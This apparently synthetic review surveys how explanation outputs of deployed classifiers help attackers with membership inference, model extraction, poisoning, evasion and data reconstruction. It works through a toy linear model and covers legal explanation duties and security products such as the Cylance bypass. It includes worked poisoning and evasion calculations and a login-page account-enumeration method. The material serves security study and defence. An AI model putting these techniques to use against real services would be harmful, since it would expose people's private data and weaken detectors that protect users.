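# How explanations help attackers of deployed classifiers: membership inference, extraction, poisoning, evasion and counterfactual leakage

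## What explanation tools return and who receives it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications into "approve" or "decline", or files into "malicious" or "harmless". Developers usually build one with machine learning, which fits the program's parameters (its internal numbers) to past records, called the training data. Once the classifier is deployed, a person or another program sends it an input and receives a prediction. Many services also return an explanation of why the input got that prediction. The field that develops such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI.

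An explanation can also help an attacker find out whether a given record was in the training data (membership inference), build a copy of the model (extraction), corrupt the data from which the model learns (poisoning), get a harmful input past the model (evasion) or recover private records. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey with a cutoff of August 2026, covers 25 studies whose attacks actually use an explanation: 13 on extraction, nine on membership inference and four on reconstructing private data, with one study counted twice. The count excludes poisoning and evasion.

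How much an explanation helps an attacker depends first on what it contains, and explanations can be very different mathematical objects.

### The classifier and its boundary

Most classifiers compute a score from an input's features, which are the numbers that describe it, and then compare the score with a threshold. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. It can be drawn as a line or curve when there are two features, and the same definition applies when there are a thousand and it can't be drawn.

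One small classifier will serve as the example throughout. It has two features, a and b, and computes the score

z = 3a + 4b − 5.

The classifier flags an input (a, b) when its score, z = 3a + 4b − 5, is above 0. The input (1, 1) scores 3 + 4 − 5 = 2, so the classifier flags it. The decision boundary is the line 3a + 4b = 5.

An ordinary prediction service returns the label, here "flagged", sometimes with a confidence. The confidence is often a probability computed from the score z as 1/(1 + e^−z), which is about 0.88 when z is 2. From the label alone, a caller learns which side of the line the input is on, but not how far away the line is or which way it runs.

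An explanation is an output returned in addition to the classifier's prediction. Oksuz and colleagues write it as e(x) = φ(f_D, x; R), where x is the input, f_D is the model trained on dataset D, φ is the explanation method, and R is whatever else the method needs, such as a set of reference records or a generator of alternative inputs. Two services with the same model but different reference data can return different explanations for the same input, and the reference data may themselves be somebody's private records. The part of a deployed service that returns e(x) is its explanation interface.

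### Gradients and saliency maps

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each feature, that give the rate at which the score changes when that feature moves a little and the others stay fixed. In the example, raising a from 1 to 1.1 takes z from 2 to 2.3, a slope of 0.3/0.1 = 3. Raising b by 0.1 instead takes z from 2 to 2.4, a slope of 4, so the gradient is (3, 4).

Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes the network's gradient, so the method needs a differentiable model. For an image classifier, the result is one number per pixel, which software can draw over the image as a heat map called a saliency map.

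On a linear model like the example, the gradient is the same at every input and equals the model's weights, so only the constant −5 is missing. On a curved model, the gradient gives the slope only at x, so an attacker has to collect many of them. If the service returns the gradient of the probability instead of the score, each number is multiplied by 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.105, and the caller receives (0.31, 0.42). The ratio is still 3 to 4. A caller who also sees the probability can calculate the factor and divide by it to recover the gradient of the score, so using the probability protects very little.

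Several better-known methods build on the gradient. SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients averages it along the straight path from a chosen baseline input to x, then multiplies each feature's average by the difference between its value in x and its value in the baseline. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer of an image network to make a coarser heat map. All of these are feature attributions, explanations that score every feature for its part in the prediction.

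### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also produces a feature attribution, but it doesn't use the model's internals. It makes many altered copies of x and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest to x, and returns the formula's coefficients. Some services also return the constant term. In the set-up of *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026), the caller receives the label, the coefficients and the constant.

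The example's score is already linear, so a plain least-squares fit to the scores recovers 3, 4 and −5 from any set of copies that do not all lie on one line. On a real network the fit is approximate, and two runs can give somewhat different answers because the copies are random.

What the caller gets is a small working model of the classifier in the neighbourhood of x. With the constant included, it yields the distance to the boundary. The distance from a point to a line is the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector:

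|z| / √(3² + 4²) = 2/5 = 0.4.

Hamdache and colleagues use LIME's local formula as a proxy for an input's distance to the decision boundary, because that distance can give a hint about whether the input was in the training data. Without an explanation, an attacker who sees only labels has to find the boundary by trial and error, which takes many queries per input.

LIME needs only the model's outputs, so an outsider with enough queries can run it against a service that offers no explanations.

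### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In machine learning, the players are the features, and the payoff is the model's score for x minus its score for a baseline, a reference input that represents absent features. The family of tools that compute Shapley values is usually called SHAP.

Take (0.5, 0.5) as the baseline. Its score is 1.5 + 2 − 5 = −1.5. To find the share that belongs to a, switch the features from their baseline values to their real values one at a time, in every possible order, and average the jumps that a causes:

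- If a goes first, the input moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.5) and the score from −1.5 to 0. The jump is 1.5.
- If a goes second, the input moves from (0.5, 1) to (1, 1) and the score from 0.5 to 2. The jump is again 1.5.

The average is 1.5. The same steps for b give 2.0 both times, so the Shapley values are (1.5, 2.0). They add up to 3.5, the rise from −1.5 to 2.

The two orders give the same result because the model is linear. In a model where features interact, the results would differ and the averaging would matter. It would also take a lot of computation, since n features have 2^n combinations of present and absent, more than a million for 20 features. Practical tools therefore take samples or use the structure of a particular kind of model. They also commonly average over a set of background records instead of using a single baseline point.

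A Shapley value depends on both the model and the input. For a linear model, it equals the weight times the feature's difference from the baseline. A caller who knows the input and the baseline can recover the weight for a as 1.5/(1 − 0.5) = 3. Someone who knows the weight and the baseline but not the input can recover the value of a as 0.5 + 1.5/3 = 1. A Shapley report about another person therefore contains some information about that person's data, whereas the gradient in this example does not, because it is (3, 4) for everybody. Because the Shapley values sum to the difference between the score for x and the baseline score, anyone who receives them and knows the baseline score can also compute the exact score for x, even if the service meant to return only a label.

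### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a changed version x′ of an input x, usually close to x, that the model would classify differently. A generator searches for such an x′ while keeping the change from x small.

In the example, the shortest way out of the flagged region is directly opposite the gradient. The direction (3, 4) has length 5, so a step of length 0.4 subtracts 0.4 × 3/5 = 0.24 from a and 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32 from b. The step ends at (0.76, 0.68), where 3 × 0.76 + 4 × 0.68 = 2.28 + 2.72 = 5, so z is 0. The classifier flags only scores above 0, so this point is unflagged and is the closest possible counterfactual. Real generators often stop slightly beyond the boundary or return a point that is not quite the nearest.

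Counterfactuals are well suited to recourse, which is advice on what a person could change to get a different decision. The advice must be limited to changes the person can make. If the applicant can change only b, the counterfactual becomes (1, 0.5), a change of 0.5, and if the applicant can change only a, it becomes (0.33, 1), a change of about 0.67. Both changes are larger than the shortest possible change of 0.4, so an attacker who treats either as the true distance to the boundary will overestimate it.

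A counterfactual reveals more than a label does, because it also provides a point at or near the boundary and that point's label. The size of the change indicates how close x is to the boundary. For the nearest counterfactual in the example, the direction of the change, (−0.24, −0.32), also has the same 3-to-4 ratio as the weights.

Some generators return a native counterfactual, which is a real record from the provider's data instead of a synthetic point. Suppose the provider holds an unflagged record (0.6, 0.7), with a score of 1.8 + 2.8 − 5 = −0.4. It lies 0.5 from the input and is a reasonable explanation. The recipient learns less about where the boundary runs from this record than from (0.76, 0.68), but gets a copy of someone else's data.

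The method also applies to images, where a counterfactual may be the same picture with some regions altered enough to change the label. Hamdache and colleagues test two counterfactual generators for images and three for tabular data.

### Influence scores and global surrogates

An influence score connects a prediction to the training records. It estimates how the model's error on x would change if one training record counted for slightly more or less. The usual estimate for a training record r is

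I(r, x) = −g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(r),

where g is the gradient of the error with respect to the model's parameters (not its input features) and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. A negative score means that more weight on r would lower the error on x.

The running example has no influence scores because they depend on the training set, and many training sets could have produced the weights 3, 4 and −5. Calculating the scores takes the training records, or at least their gradients, so Oksuz and colleagues class this as a method that usually requires access to the model and the training process. A developer tracing a labelling error might see a list of the most influential records, but an outside customer rarely would. A list that does reach an outsider gives them a direct reference to the training set. Among the other explanations in this section, only a native counterfactual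 drawn from the training data does this.

A global surrogate is a simple model, often a small decision tree, that the provider trains to imitate the complicated one over all its inputs. The provider releases it once instead of answering query by query. For the example classifier, the surrogate might be the rule "flag if a is above 2/3 and b is above 3/4". A surrogate's quality can be measured by its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the target. If a and b are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the real classifier flags a triangle with an area of 1/6, and the rule flags a rectangle inside that triangle with an area of 1/12. They disagree on the remaining 1/12 of inputs, so the fidelity is 11/12, or about 92%. For instance, the rule misses (1, 0.6), which the real classifier flags with a score of 0.4.

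Anyone who has a global surrogate has a rough copy of the whole model without needing an attack. Oksuz and colleagues point out that limiting the number of queries offers no protection once the surrogate is released.

### Why providers release explanations

Developers want explanations for debugging, and auditors want them for similar reasons. If a saliency map shows an image classifier relying on the hospital's stamp in the corner of a scan, something has gone wrong in training. Staff who act on a model's output, such as clinicians and the analysts who review a security product's alerts, also need explanations, because a label alone doesn't help them tell a sound prediction from a fluke.

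Many organisations rent their models through machine learning as a service, where a platform hosts the model and customers send it queries. These platforms have reasons to keep the model's internals and data secret. According to Hamdache and colleagues, some of them offer explanation tools because customers in medicine and credit cannot responsibly use a model without explanations of its outputs. The tools substitute for openness about the model, yet they can reveal some of what the platform keeps secret.

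The person who receives an explanation is often not the person it concerns. A bank employee (the caller) may send a query about an applicant's (the data subject's) record, and the answer may then stay in a letter or case file for years. Oksuz and colleagues argue that a security analysis should name the caller, the data subject and the adversary separately, because "black-box" means only that the attacker cannot see the model's parameters.

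### Legal duties to explain

In the European Union, the main duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same information when they collect or obtain the data. Lawyers disputed for years whether this gave people a right to have an individual decision explained. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22) that it does.

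The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her little about how it had reached her score, and what it did tell her suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. The expert thought she should also receive a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information she was given.

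The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different view of what an explanation is for. The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used and how, so that she can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every computing step achieves that. The judges suggested that, for profiling of this kind, a court could accept information on how far a variation in the personal data would have changed the result. In the example, this would be "with b at 0.5 instead of 1, the system would not have flagged you". This is very nearly a counterfactual, though the judgment does not use the word. The Court does not oblige companies to publish the model, but the form of explanation it suggests marks a point on the decision boundary.

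Companies may object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. Under the ruling, they must then give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case. A national law that always denies access when a trade secret is at stake is incompatible with the GDPR. A native counterfactual that describes an identifiable person would raise the same problem of revealing other people's data.

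The judgment does not require a service to explain arbitrary inputs at high volume. A person has the right to an explanation of a decision about them and can exercise it "at reasonable intervals", in the words of the GDPR's recital 63. An attack that needs thousands of explained queries therefore depends on an interface that the provider chose to build.

The EU's AI Act adds a second right. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and access to essential services, except critical infrastructure. It applies only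 where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, interprets this to mean that Article 86 does not apply wherever the GDPR's right to an explanation does. Article 86 would then matter mainly when a person makes the decision based on a system's output, since the GDPR's rules on automated decisions centre on those made without a human decision-maker.

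On paper, the right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, when the AI Act became generally applicable (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*), because the article has no later date of its own. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. It also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market by that date, unless the design later changes significantly, and sets a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. The right may therefore have little force before the end of 2027, since it is unclear how a person can invoke a right against a high-risk system before the classification rules apply.

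In the United States, the clearest duty to explain a decision applies to credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that turns down an applicant to state why in an adverse-action notice. The notice must give the specific, principal reasons, and these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). The Fair Credit Reporting Act has a separate notice requirement, according to the American Bar Association's *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI*.

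The official guidance on how this duty applies to machine learning has been less stable than the duty itself. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) warned lenders with complex models that they often could not just tick reasons on its sample forms. In May 2025 it withdrew a 2022 circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* shows. Withdrawing a circular does not repeal a regulation, and the law firm Hudson Cook, in *Sharpen Your Edge*, considers the notice requirements fully intact. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* lists the three main areas of change as disparate-impact liability, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes.

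An adverse-action notice reveals far less than the explanations used for attacks in research papers. If the running example were a credit model, with "flagged" meaning "declined", the letter might list b as the main reason and a as another. The applicant would learn which features mattered, and perhaps their order of importance, but would not receive the values (3, 4), (1.5, 2.0) or (0.76, 0.68).

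## How the attacker and each attack are defined formally

Each attack needs its own definition of success, because an explanation that barely helps with one may be decisive in another. In the definitions below, f(x) is the class the deployed model predicts for an input x, o(x) is the prediction output the service returns (a label or a confidence), e(x) is the explanation, D is the training data and K is anything else the attacker knows.

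### Membership inference

The attacker holds a record x and wants to know whether it was in D. The attack is a test that returns 1 for "member" and 0 for "non-member":

A(x, o(x), e(x), K) ∈ {0, 1}.

Researchers often describe the test as a game. *A Survey of Privacy-Preserving Model Explanations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) sets out a version that Pawelczyk and colleagues devised for counterfactuals. The model's owner trains on D, then tosses a coin to decide whether to draw x from the training records or from the population at large. Either way, the owner draws only from records that got the unfavourable decision, since those are the people who receive recourse. The owner then generates a counterfactual x′ and gives the attacker both x and x′. The attacker knows the training algorithm and the recourse method, and has to guess which source x came from.

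One strategy is to answer "member" whenever the distance from x to x′ is at least a threshold τ, because training records tend to lie further from the boundary. With τ = 0.3, the example classifier's input (1, 1) counts as a member, since its nearest counterfactual is 0.4 away. The input (1, 0.6) is only 0.4/5 = 0.08 from the boundary, so it counts as a non-member. Either answer may be wrong, because a record can lie far from the boundary for reasons unrelated to training. An evaluation therefore needs both the true-positive rate, Pr[A = 1 | x ∈ D], and the false-positive rate, Pr[A = 1 | x ∉ D], which are equal when the attacker guesses blindly.

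### Extraction

The attacker builds a surrogate model g that agrees with f. The measure is fidelity, which Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, define relative to a distribution or set of inputs P. In the notation used here:

fid_P(f, g) = Pr[f(x) = g(x)] for x drawn from P.

Fidelity can depend heavily on the choice of P. The surrogate rule "flag if a is above 2/3 and b is above 3/4" has a fidelity of about 92% when P is uniform over the unit square, but it agrees with the classifier on only 50% of the inputs that the classifier flags, and on no inputs within 0.05 of (1, 0.6). Some attackers want a surrogate that agrees with f on every possible input, not just on average, or want the parameters themselves.

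### Poisoning

A poisoner acts before or during training. The attacker adds a set B of at most m records to the training data, and the developer trains on the mixture. This makes a problem with two levels:

maximise U(θ\*) over B, where θ\* = argmin_θ L(θ; D ∪ B) and |B| ≤ m.

At the inner level, the developer trains the model as usual, picking the parameters θ\* that minimise the training error L. At the outer level, the attacker picks B to maximise U, the attacker's measure of success. U might be the trained model's overall error rate. For a backdoor, it would be the error rate on inputs carrying a chosen pattern, usually with the condition that the model behaves normally on other inputs.

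Suppose a developer sets a malware detector's threshold halfway between the average scores of the harmless and malicious training files. The harmless files score 1, 2 and 3, and the malicious files score 7, 8 and 9. The threshold is (2 + 8)/2 = 5, so the detector flags a file that scores 5.5. If an attacker adds one file labelled harmless with a score of v, the harmless average becomes (6 + v)/4. To let the 5.5 file through, the threshold must rise to at least 5.5. This requires a harmless average of at least 3, so v must be at least 6.

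That calculation is easy because "training" here means taking two averages. With a neural network, testing a candidate B exactly would take a new training run, so attackers look for shortcuts. An explanation can provide one by showing which features the model relies on.

### Evasion

An evader leaves the model alone and changes the input. Starting from an x that the model flags, the attacker looks for an x̃ such that

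f(x̃) = unflagged, d(x, x̃) ≤ ε and x̃ ∈ S.

Here d measures the size of the change, ε is the largest change the attacker will accept, and S is the set of inputs the attacker can produce. For the input (1, 1), a budget of ε = 0.4 is just enough, because (0.76, 0.68) is unflagged. Noppel and Wressnegger represent limited control with a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which features the attacker can alter. With the mask (0, 1), the attacker can change only b and needs ε = 0.5. For software or network traffic, inputs in S must also meet the problem-space constraint that the altered file still runs or the altered traffic still follows the protocol.

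A counterfactual generator solves almost the same problem for a rejected applicant, and Nguyen and colleagues note that the two literatures use similar optimisation methods. The main difference is S. For example, a malware author cannot use a counterfactual that lowers feature b by 0.32 if that change would break the program.

### Inversion

In inversion, the attacker works backwards from the outputs to a record. The attack computes an estimate

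x̂ = R(o(x), e(x), K)

and succeeds if d(x̂, x) is small. When the attacker wants only one hidden feature, such as a person's sex, the attack is called attribute inference, which Oksuz and colleagues treat as partial inversion. Its accuracy means little without a baseline. If 70% of applicants have the attribute, an attacker who guesses "yes" every time is right 70% of the time, and an attack with 72% accuracy has gained almost nothing.

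The recovered record may come from the training data, but in several of the explanation attacks it is the input that the service has just explained. The model may never have trained on that input, so protecting the training data does not protect the person the input describes.

### Where counterfactual leakage fits

Counterfactual leakage is sometimes listed as a fifth attack alongside membership inference, extraction, poisoning and evasion. The categories overlap because the other four are named for the attacker's goal, while counterfactual leakage is named for the source of the information.

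The counterfactual (0.76, 0.68) for the input (1, 1) can serve four different aims. Someone copying the model gets a point on the decision boundary, and someone testing membership gets the distance between the input and the counterfactual, 0.4. An evader can submit the counterfactual as an input, if it is feasible, and a poisoner learns which features change the classification. If the service instead returns the native counterfactual (0.6, 0.7), the recipient may be able to link a real record to a named person, a privacy breach not covered by any of the four aims.

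Counterfactuals appear in eight of the 25 studies that Oksuz and colleagues cover. They count only one study, by Kuppa and Le-Khac, under both extraction and membership inference, and it uses counterfactuals for both attacks. A provider who claims to have stopped counterfactual leakage therefore has to say which use of counterfactuals it has blocked.

### The six parts of a threat model

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Oksuz and colleagues write it as

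T = ⟨G, K_M, O, A_E, K_D, Q⟩.

- G is the goal and the asset at risk, such as the secrecy of the model or of one applicant's record.
- K_M is knowledge of the model, including its parameters, architecture and training data.
- O is the prediction output, for instance a bare label or a full set of confidences.
- A_E is explanation acquisition, meaning which explanation the attacker gets and how.
- K_D is auxiliary data and knowledge, such as similar records on which to train shadow models.
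- Q is the query budget, together with whether the attacker can choose later queries in the light of earlier answers.

The most useful part of this scheme is that it separates K_M from A_E. A service can keep its parameters secret and still return the exact gradient with every prediction. Researchers use "black-box" both for that service and for one that returns only a label, such as "flagged", even though one answer from the first reveals the example classifier's weights.

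The six parts mostly describe what an attacker can learn, so a threat model for an attack that changes data needs more detail. For poisoning, it must also state how many training records the attacker can add or alter (m), and for evasion, it must state ε and S.

### Five ways to obtain an explanation

Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five acquisition paths:

- Target-released: the attacker sends a query and the service returns the explanation. A customer who submits (1, 1) and receives (0.76, 0.68) is on this path.
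- Attacker-derived: the attacker computes the explanation from the model's predictions, for example by running LIME from outside or by explaining a surrogate. Yan and colleagues' XaMEA attack includes targets that do not offer explanations.
- Secondary disclosure: a service explains somebody else's record, and the report later leaks or its owner shares it. Luo and colleagues reconstruct customers' private inputs from such reports.
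- Privileged access: the attacker uses quantities available only during training or debugging. Cohen and colleagues infer membership from self-influence, the influence score of a record on its own prediction.
- Released global artifact: the provider publishes a surrogate of the whole model, which anyone can then study offline. Naretto and colleagues test such surrogates for membership leakage.

An attack can combine paths. In Luo and colleagues' attack, the attacker first sends their own inputs to the service to learn how features relate to Shapley values, then applies that knowledge to another customer's report.

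The roles of caller, data subject and adversary can shift during such an attack. In the first stage, the adversary is both the caller and the data subject. In the second, the adversary may be a stranger who found an applicant's report in a stolen mailbox. A limit on queries per account could slow the first stage, but it has no effect on a report that has already been sent.

### Marginal leakage

To find out what an explanation adds, one has to compare the attacker with the same attacker minus the explanation. Oksuz and colleagues call the difference marginal leakage:

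Δ_XAI = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q).

M is any measure that increases with attack success, such as fidelity. The target, attack method, background knowledge K and budget Q stay fixed.

The running example shows that how much gradients leak depends on both O and Q. Suppose the attacker knows that the model is linear and the service returns the score z. The two weights and the constant are unknown. With the gradient, one query at (1, 1) returns z = 2 and the gradient (3, 4), so the constant is 2 − 3 − 4 = −5. Without the gradient, one query gives a single equation in three unknowns, so at Q = 1 the gradient makes a large difference. At Q = 3 it makes none, because the scores at (1, 1), (1.1, 1) and (1, 1.1) are 2, 2.3 and 2.4, and these also determine the whole model. A linear model with a thousand features would take 1,001 score queries. If the service returned only labels, three queries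 would not be enough even for the two-feature model, and the gradient would help far more.

Few studies isolate this difference, mostly because researchers tend to introduce a new attack method together with the new signal. Suppose an old attack without explanations succeeds 60% of the time and a new attack with them succeeds 75%. If the new attack would have reached 70% without explanations, the marginal leakage is five points, and the other ten come from the better method. Liu and colleagues' membership attack has this problem, since according to Oksuz and colleagues it still beats older attacks by a wide margin when Liu's team removes the explanations. Yan and colleagues' extraction attack, DTMEA, allows a cleaner comparison within one design. Adding explanations raised the surrogate's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and by up to 9.25 on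 CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

Even the query budget is hard to hold fixed. One request for a LIME explanation counts as one query for the caller, but the server may run the model many times to answer it. The fair comparison could be one ordinary prediction or hundreds, depending on whether the study measures the resources the attacker uses or the information released.

### Other classifications

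Security researchers have long described attackers by their knowledge, capabilities and goals. Kuppa and Le-Khac's table adds strategy, meaning how the attacker carries out the attack. Oksuz and colleagues leave out strategy and divide the other three into six parts, splitting knowledge into model and data, and capabilities into outputs, explanations and queries.

Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, start by identifying the people involved as model users, model designers and adversaries. They then sort the offensive uses of explanations by the classic security properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Extraction, membership inference and inversion violate confidentiality, while evasion, poisoning and backdoors are grouped together under integrity and availability. Nguyen and colleagues cite a scheme that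 splits this second group. In that scheme, evasion and backdoors violate integrity, while poisoning that raises the general error rate violates availability. This division makes sense because a backdoored model has to keep working well on ordinary inputs to go unnoticed.

For privacy attacks, Nguyen and colleagues connect each attack to the types of explanation it exploits. That helps a developer who has already chosen, say, Shapley values and wants to know the published risks. It is less helpful for judging whether an attacker could obtain the explanation, which the acquisition paths describe. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025), a review of 57 articles, also includes unintentional risks. A native counterfactual can expose someone's finances without an attack, and a classification that covers only attacks would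 omit this risk.

### Exploiting an explanation and falsifying one

Much of the literature on explanations and security is about a different problem, in which the attacker tampers with the explanation itself. Pachl, Langer and colleagues, in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, separate attacks on explanations from attacks that explanations enhance. In the simplest attack on an explanation, the attacker changes x to x̃ so that

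f(x̃) = f(x), but e(x̃) differs from e(x).

In their example, the diagnosis from a CT scan stays the same but the highlighted region moves, so a radiologist might take a biopsy from the wrong place.

The two groups overlap. Pachl and colleagues describe the explanation-enhanced attack on a prediction as changing that prediction while keeping the explanation similar, which involves some control over the explanation. A simpler distinction is what the attacker does with the explanation. An attacker exploits an explanation by reading it to gain something else and falsifies one by controlling what another person will read, though a single attack can do both.

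*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) presents TSEF, a falsification attack that pushes a classifier towards a label the attacker chooses while keeping the explanation consistent with the original class. It did this on all four benchmarks tested. An auditor who takes a stable explanation as a sign of a sound decision would miss the attack. The provider can also be the adversary, as in fairwashing, where it manipulates explanations to make a biased model look fair (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023, *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*).

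Noppel and Wressnegger classify such attacks by what the adversary can change (the input, the model or the whole system) and by whether the prediction, the explanation or neither stays the same. In 2024 they considered the relevance of poisoned training data to these attacks an open question. In his 2026 dissertation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, Noppel listed dataset manipulation as a separate capability and presented attacks that combine poisoned data with altered inputs.

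Falsifying an explanation usually takes more access than exploiting one. Pachl and colleagues found that most attacks on explanations assume knowledge of the model's architecture, its weights and the explanation method, which a malicious insider is more likely to have than a customer.

### How the assumptions compare with practice

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry, conducted between April and July 2023. The answers are self-reported, and the sample leans towards Europe and North America. The answers cover K_M, O and Q better than A_E, because the survey did not ask about explanations. The researchers also dropped a planned question about withholding confidence scores because pre-tests showed it was too specific.

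About a third of respondents (32.8%) let third parties send queries and see the outputs but gave them no access to the training data or the model's weights. A quarter (25.1%) gave third parties no access at all. White-box evasion, where the attacker can see the model and choose its inputs, was possible for 4.1% of respondents, while black-box evasion was possible for 34.6%.

Poisoning research assumes that attackers have considerable access to training data. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier survey that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data and the other three altered more. Only 6.6% of Grosse and colleagues' own respondents said that outsiders could access their training data. Attackers can also plant records in public sources that developers collect data from, but 30.3% of respondents used no public data, and another 20.4% took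 less than a tenth of their training data from public sources.

The query budgets match just as badly:

| Queries | Model-stealing papers that need this many (of 40) | Respondents who allow this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |

The remaining 19.1% did not answer. Most of the papers need a budget in the range that respondents reported least often.

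Explanations could matter here because they reduce the number of queries an attack needs. Oksuz and colleagues cite an extraction attack that needed 10 gradient queries where labels alone took 1,000. In the survey, about 24% of respondents allow enough queries for a 1,000-query attack, and at most 44% allow enough for a 10-query attack. The 44% is an upper bound because some respondents who allow fewer than 100 queries may allow fewer than 10, and the 10-query attack works only where the service returns gradients.

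## Security services that give reasons, and a study that attacked them four ways

Security classifiers face outsiders who have good reason to keep querying them, unlike a loan applicant, who usually wants one decision explained once. Several kinds of security product also give these outsiders reasons for their decisions. A malware author, for example, can submit a file to a scanning service, read why the scanner flagged it, change the file and submit it again from another account.

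Defenders also need explanations. Nadeem and colleagues read more than 300 papers and classified 75 studies of explainable machine learning in security. In 58% of these, the explanations help people who work with a detector, such as an analyst who wants to know why it called a program malicious. Only 14% included user studies. They also criticise papers that offer explanations to users and designers but expose those explanations to adversaries. Analysts and attackers use explanations in similar ways, so a service can't easily tell them apart by their requests. The attacker can also be malware that acts on an explanation automatically.

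### Where outsiders see the reasons

File-scanning services are the most open setting. VirusTotal runs an uploaded file through many antivirus engines and shows which of them flagged it. Its Code Insight tool also describes the file in plain English. In one example from VirusTotal (2025), the tool identified a Flash file as a game and listed what made it look suspicious: obfuscated code, cryptographic functions and the collection of system details. Games often do these things to prevent copying or tampering, and the tool found no malicious behaviour. In another, it caught a malicious SVG image that every antivirus engine had missed.

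Code Insight explains the file rather than the engines' decisions, so an engine may have flagged the game for a reason that isn't on the list. It also doesn't reveal the engines' weights or thresholds. A malware author who reads its account learns what generally looks suspicious, but changing those features may have little effect on a particular engine's score. A feature attribution computed from the engine itself would help the author more. If it gave obfuscated code a score of 1.5 and every other feature 0.2 or less, the author would know what to change first.

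Reports on web addresses raise the same issue. Suppose a report flags a phishing page because its domain was registered yesterday and it uses a copied bank logo. The page's owner can wait for the domain to age, but the fraud may not work without the logo. How much a reason helps an attacker therefore depends on whether the attacker can change the feature without breaking the attack, which is the problem-space constraint.

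Login pages give reasons to people who have not yet proved who they are. A page might refuse a login with "There is no account with this address" or "The password is wrong." Someone with 1,000 leaked email addresses can use the difference to find out which belong to customers. A password-reset form with similar replies works just as well. This attack takes no machine learning, and it exposes the customer list rather than the training data.

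Some sites also use a classifier to score each login attempt by device, place and time. A message such as "we don't recognise this device" reveals a feature that affected the score, and "try again from a device you have used before" is recourse. The site could give everyone the same vague reply, but honest customers would have more trouble getting back into their accounts.

Reports from network anomaly detectors normally go to an organisation's own analysts. An outsider who finds a leaked report gets a single explanation of somebody else's traffic. An intruder who can read the alert console is in a much stronger position, because they can send traffic, see the reasons for any alert and adjust what they send next.

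Some providers ship the model to the customer's device so that it works without a network connection. The device's owner can then run the model as often as they like, without the provider's limits on requests. They can also try to reverse-engineer the software to recover the model's parameters. If they succeed, an explanation saves them some computation but reveals nothing they could not work out from the model.

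Cloud explanation services have two layers of customers, the companies that rent the platform and the people who use those companies' apps. A company puts its own model on the platform and turns on explanations for its developers. If its app passes the platform's whole response to users instead of only the label, every user can get explanations too, perhaps without anyone having decided that they should.

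### Two detectors that exposed their scores

In 2019, outside researchers studied two commercial detectors with the help of output that the vendors had made available for other purposes.

The first was Cylance's antivirus software, which used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or benign. In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber announced that it could get most malicious files past the product. According to the firm's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the product's verbose log recorded a score for each file, from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most benign. The model file shipped with the product, so the researchers could also study the model directly.

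*Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public notice from the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates responses to software flaws, gives two success rates for the bypass. It reportedly worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested, while Cylance measured 50% in its internal tests. CERT considered the effort low because an attacker did not have to rewrite the malware.

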